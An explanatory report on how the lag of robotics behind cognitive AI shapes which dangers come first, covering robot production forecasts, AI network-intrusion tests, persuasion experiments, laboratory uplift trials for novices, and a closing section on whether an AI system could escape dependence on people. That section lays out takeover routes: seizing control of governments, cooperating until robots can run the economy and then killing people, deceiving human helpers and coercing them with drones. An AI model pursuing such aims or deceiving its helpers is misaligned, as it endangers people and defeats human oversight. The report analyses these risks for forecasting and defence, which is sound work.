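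Binder's forecast of fast growth doesn't depend on household robots either. The workforce he describes is mostly factory arms, self-driving excavators and machines that move materials, and he says the potential speed of growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace babysitters. Owners would have good reason to use the first capable robots to make more robots, so housework could remain manual for some years into an industrial explosion.

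### How fast factories could build robots

Denain and Rivière, the two Epoch AI researchers who graded robots' household skills, also estimated how quickly companies could produce robots if demand suddenly became enormous. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) puts 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoids, 570,000 robot arms and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

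The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, a second type, impose the same limit, since 2 million are made a year and each robot needs four. Both limits assume that no other industry uses any reducers, so the real limit is lower. Hands with many joints would lower it further. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison.

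Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow at least fourfold by 2030 even without a surge in demand. New factories take time to build. With unlimited funding, a Chinese company might build one in six to nine months, while most Western countries need two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

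They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. They judge that by the end of 2030 a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. A comparison with wartime production of tanks and aircraft gives a higher range, 10 to 30 million. Governments at war could order whole industries to switch, but the profits from replacing manual workers might attract even more money.

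Building three million humanoid robots a year would change little at first. A humanoid that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does about 47 hours of human work a week, roughly one full-time job. Billions of people do physical work, so a year's production would add well under 1% to the world's physical labour. If production started at 3 million in 2031 and doubled every year, the world would have built a billion humanoids by 2039. If it doubled every two years, that would take until about 2045. A later breakthrough in robotics would make both dates later.

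These dates could be too late, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion and leave out robots that help build robots. Davidson and MacAskill expect both conditions to change. Simpler machines, such as stationary folding robots, could also arrive sooner than humanoids.

### What would change the forecasts

Spending on AI services would help settle the argument between Barnett and Jones. If prices keep falling and businesses spend a growing share of their income on using AI, the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs is probably above 1. A falling share, like the one for computers since 2000, would support Jones. Spending on building data centres should not count, because it reflects what investors expect rather than what customers buy.

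Forethought's argument would be much stronger if AI devised a learning method in a data centre that then let a robot learn a new chore from a few hours of practice. Such a result could appear before a full intelligence explosion. The argument would be weaker if agents kept improving on scored problems for several more years while experts kept rejecting their answers to open questions. Epoch AI has listed more than 60 tasks in AI research and rated how far AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. Repeating those ratings every year would show whether the automation of choosing research questions is catching up with the automation of engineering.

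Narayanan and Kapoor would have the most trouble explaining a home robot that went from its first reliable demonstration to millions of insured users in two or three years. Their view would look much stronger if robots worked well in independent home trials and still took ten years to spread. Slow sales of robots that don't work well are not evidence for it.

Orders for reducers and new factories should be the earliest sign of coming mass production, since companies must place them a year or more before the robots appear. Denain and Rivière expect existing plans to at least double reducer output by 2028. A much larger increase would mean manufacturers were preparing for millions of robots, though they could still be wrong about what the robots will be able to do.

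## Which dangerous capabilities arrive first

Because AI is automating cognitive work before physical work, some of its dangers are also likely to come before others. A capability that works entirely through a computer needs only a good enough model, while one that involves handling objects also needs a capable robot or a person willing to do the work. If the need for physical work is the main influence on timing, the capabilities at the top of this table should arrive before those at the bottom.

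| Capability | Physical action it needs | Evidence by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer intrusion | None | Models have broken into a well-defended test network without help |
| Large-scale persuasion | None | Conversations with models shift political opinions in experiments |
| Automated AI research | None, apart from keeping data centres running | Strong engineering, weak choice of questions |
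| Biological misuse | Laboratory work | Models beat virologists on written questions; laboratory results are mixed |
| Attacks by drones | Flight, plus people to load and repair the drones | Flying is well developed; upkeep is still manual |
| Running power stations and chip factories without people | Nearly every manual skill | Far beyond present robots |

The evidence broadly follows this order, but AI agents' ability to do AI research has lagged behind their ability to break into computers, even though neither requires physical work. An agent can usually tell whether it has broken into a network, but not whether a research question was worth asking.

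### Capabilities that need no hands

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test whether AI agents can break into them. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these simulations, succeeding in three of ten attempts against a small, weakly defended network.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took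 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Three conditions made this test easier than attacking a real company, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The lack of a security team may matter most, since an alert team would have had hours to notice the intrusion. Safeguards should make the public version less useful to criminals, but they don't help if someone steals the model or bypasses them.

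Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its risk framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at its launch in November, and AISI considers that its results support the rating for both models.

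Zero Energy is good evidence that the models can carry out a whole attack. The evidence on unknown flaws is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the most difficult group.

A cyberattack can cause physical damage without a robot, because computers already control pumps, valves and power grids. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview got through AISI's simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Cyber chief* that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

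So far, these abilities have grown faster than observed harm. In September, about two months before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. The title of RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that lack of skill may stop fewer attackers in future.

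Automated AI research is dangerous mainly because it could improve other capabilities faster than people can test them. Agents are already good at the engineering part of this research, as the data-compression test showed, but they still choose research questions poorly.

Persuasion needs only a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part and answered questions about their opinions. It is probably harder to change how people vote when they can just close the chat window.

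### What novices can do in a laboratory

Biological misuse is a mixed case. A model can supply knowledge, but somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

Models overtook specialists in written expertise some time ago. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that arise in virology laboratories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists in early 2025.

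Tests like this measure the model rather than the person using it. Researchers therefore also measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks. Novices using leading models from mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The written and multiple-choice results came from ten people, who each did many tasks.

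The largest trial of physical laboratory work used models from the same period. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks from June to August 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

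Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety filters off. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 from early August. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them.

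So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are consistent with a small benefit or none, but not with a fivefold benefit from those models.

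AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which 69% of participants managed with AI and 55% managed without it. Participants with AI also got further through most tasks, even when they didn't finish. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what to do with your hands.

It's tempting to conclude that the models knew enough and the novices' hands let them down. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give good reason to doubt this. In November 2026, their team from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND published an analysis of the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Participants had to choose the right materials and method at a computer before starting the practical work:

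- 17 of the 77 never requested any materials.
- 31 used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their last attempt.
- 17 made the right choices but failed in the laboratory.
- 12 succeeded.

Far more people had therefore gone wrong at the computer than the original coding of the results suggested. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Some of those 31 people would surely have failed at the bench anyway, but part of the apparent barrier of manual skill was a weakness in the models that is now shrinking.

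AISI's own studies point to greater uplift. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus. It also quotes AISI's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. That finding is hard to weigh against the randomised trial without the number of participants or a comparison group's success rate.

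No large published trial has yet measured how much the models of late 2026 help novices in a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices only wrote plans. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

### How much hands-on skill still protects

The dispute centres on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on it as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes master difficult practical work. But it is a single case, chosen because it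 succeeded, and chemical reactions may tolerate more error than work with living cells.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak point out that "tacit knowledge" covers very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier but argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it.

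The study by Hong and colleagues, known as the Active Site trial, provides evidence for both sides. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, a task that experts had thought would depend on a mentor. Yet about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks. Real conditions would have been harder, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to link the tasks into one continuous project.

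Even a strong laboratory barrier doesn't cancel the effect of better advice. Suppose a novice needs both a sound plan and successful laboratory work, and that AI improves only the planning:

- without AI: 20% chance of a sound plan × 6% chance in the laboratory = 1.2%
- with AI: 80% × 6% = 4.8%

These figures are invented, and real attempts would involve further steps. The difficulty of laboratory work keeps the overall chance below 6%, but the risk still quadruples. AI could also help people who already have laboratory skills, for whom the barrier is much lower. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient over several rounds of experiments. Trials that measure how much AI helps experts are harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

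Automated laboratories could remove some of the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of the breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner points out that the system still depends on human expertise, but the person making the request no longer has to supply it.

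More flexible laboratory robots are improving too. *BioAgent* (2026) tested a robot on single steps such as picking up a dish, putting back a pipette and tightening a cap. In 50 trials of each of a dozen steps, it succeeded 84% to 100% of the time, while three other systems managed 36% to 82%. But a robot that fails 3% of the time on each step would still succeed in all 50 trials about one time in five, and it would spoil nearly half of all 20-step procedures. *LabVLA* (2026), which trained a robot model on simulated laboratory work, describes a "substantial" gap between its results and a system that people would trust with a real experiment.

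Contract laboratories already do experiments for paying customers, so a customer's own lack of skill is no longer the main obstacle. Protection against misuse comes from staff who check what customers are ordering and why. An automated laboratory needs equally careful checks, because it may have nobody at the bench who would notice that an experiment looks wrong.

### Whether AI could do without people

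The same dependence on manual work underlies an argument against the most extreme fear about AI, that a system with its own goals could soon eliminate humanity. AI runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. People do nearly all the physical work that keeps data centres running, from maintaining power lines to supplying chip factories. An AI system that killed or disabled those people would soon stop running.

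Electricity is probably the tightest constraint. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after six and a half years. Many power stations would stop much sooner without staff or fuel deliveries.

The argument is strong against a near-term plan to eliminate everyone, provided the system wants to keep running and understands what it depends on. It is much weaker against a takeover. A dictator depends on farmers, engineers and soldiers but doesn't take orders from them. An AI system could likewise gain control over governments or armies while people went on doing the physical work. It could also wait, as in one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), where the AI systems cooperate with people until robots can run the economy, then kill the people.

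People who find the argument too comforting reply that an AI system could get human help without revealing its aims. An electrician who repairs a substation, for example, doesn't usually ask which customers will use the power. The system could pay for help through ordinary companies, persuade people that its cause is good, or deceive them about who they are working for.

This reply is convincing for small numbers of people and ordinary jobs. Controlling a large workforce would be harder, because contracts and payments leave records, and workers can strike or talk to the police once they suspect something. The persuasion experiments don't show that a model could keep thousands of people working against their own interests for years. But human leverage works only if people realise what is happening and agree to act, and some may benefit from carrying on.

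Drones also weaken the argument, because an AI system could use them to threaten people who refused to cooperate. Drones mostly have to navigate, and robots navigate far better than they handle objects, so a system could gain the means to use force long before it had robots that could repair a power station. People still build, load and maintain drones, so the system would need at least some willing helpers, though perhaps far fewer than the number of people it could coerce.

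How long this dependence will last is uncertain. Even if robot production grows quickly, replacing people everywhere would probably take many years. But to survive without people, an AI system would need to replace only those who supply its power, chips and repairs. Nobody has a good count of those jobs, because a chip factory relies on a long chain of suppliers.

### Which warnings come early

Defenders should expect less warning of computer attacks than of other dangerous uses of AI. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on a weak network, and seven months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on a hardened one. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer. A new model can also reach many users at once, while a company may need months to replace old equipment. Organisations therefore have to strengthen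 their systems before they see attacks rise. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* tells all organisations that the risks they face have changed.

AI can help find and repair flaws, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use it as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent may be able to try again after a mistake, while a mistake by an agent altering a hospital's live network could cause the kind of shutdown the hospital is trying to prevent.

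There is more warning in biology, if somebody looks for it. Models beat virologists on written questions in early 2025, before there was good evidence that models greatly helped novices in the laboratory. Written tests can therefore give early warning, and laboratory trials can show how serious the danger has become. But the trials are slow. The Active Site study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. The METR researcher who helped run it proposes perhaps two such trials a year, with developers preparing safeguards before the results come in.

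A large effect in one of those trials would be serious, though not proof of an imminent disaster. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Checks on laboratory orders would still be useful then, because they don't depend on what information a model contains or whether its safeguards work.

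An economy that could run without people should be the easiest to see coming, because companies would first have to order parts, build factories and put large numbers of robots to work in mines, power stations and chip plants. There may be less warning of new military drone capabilities, since governments often keep their drone programmes secret and a software update can change what existing drones do.

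Slow progress in household robots is relevant mainly to this last kind of danger, and even there it is an imperfect guide. Housework is hard for robots because objects and rooms vary so much. Hackers don't have to deal with that variety, and automated laboratories avoid much of it by using standard containers and fixed equipment. Power stations and chip factories are also more orderly than family kitchens, so robots might learn to maintain them before they can do housework.
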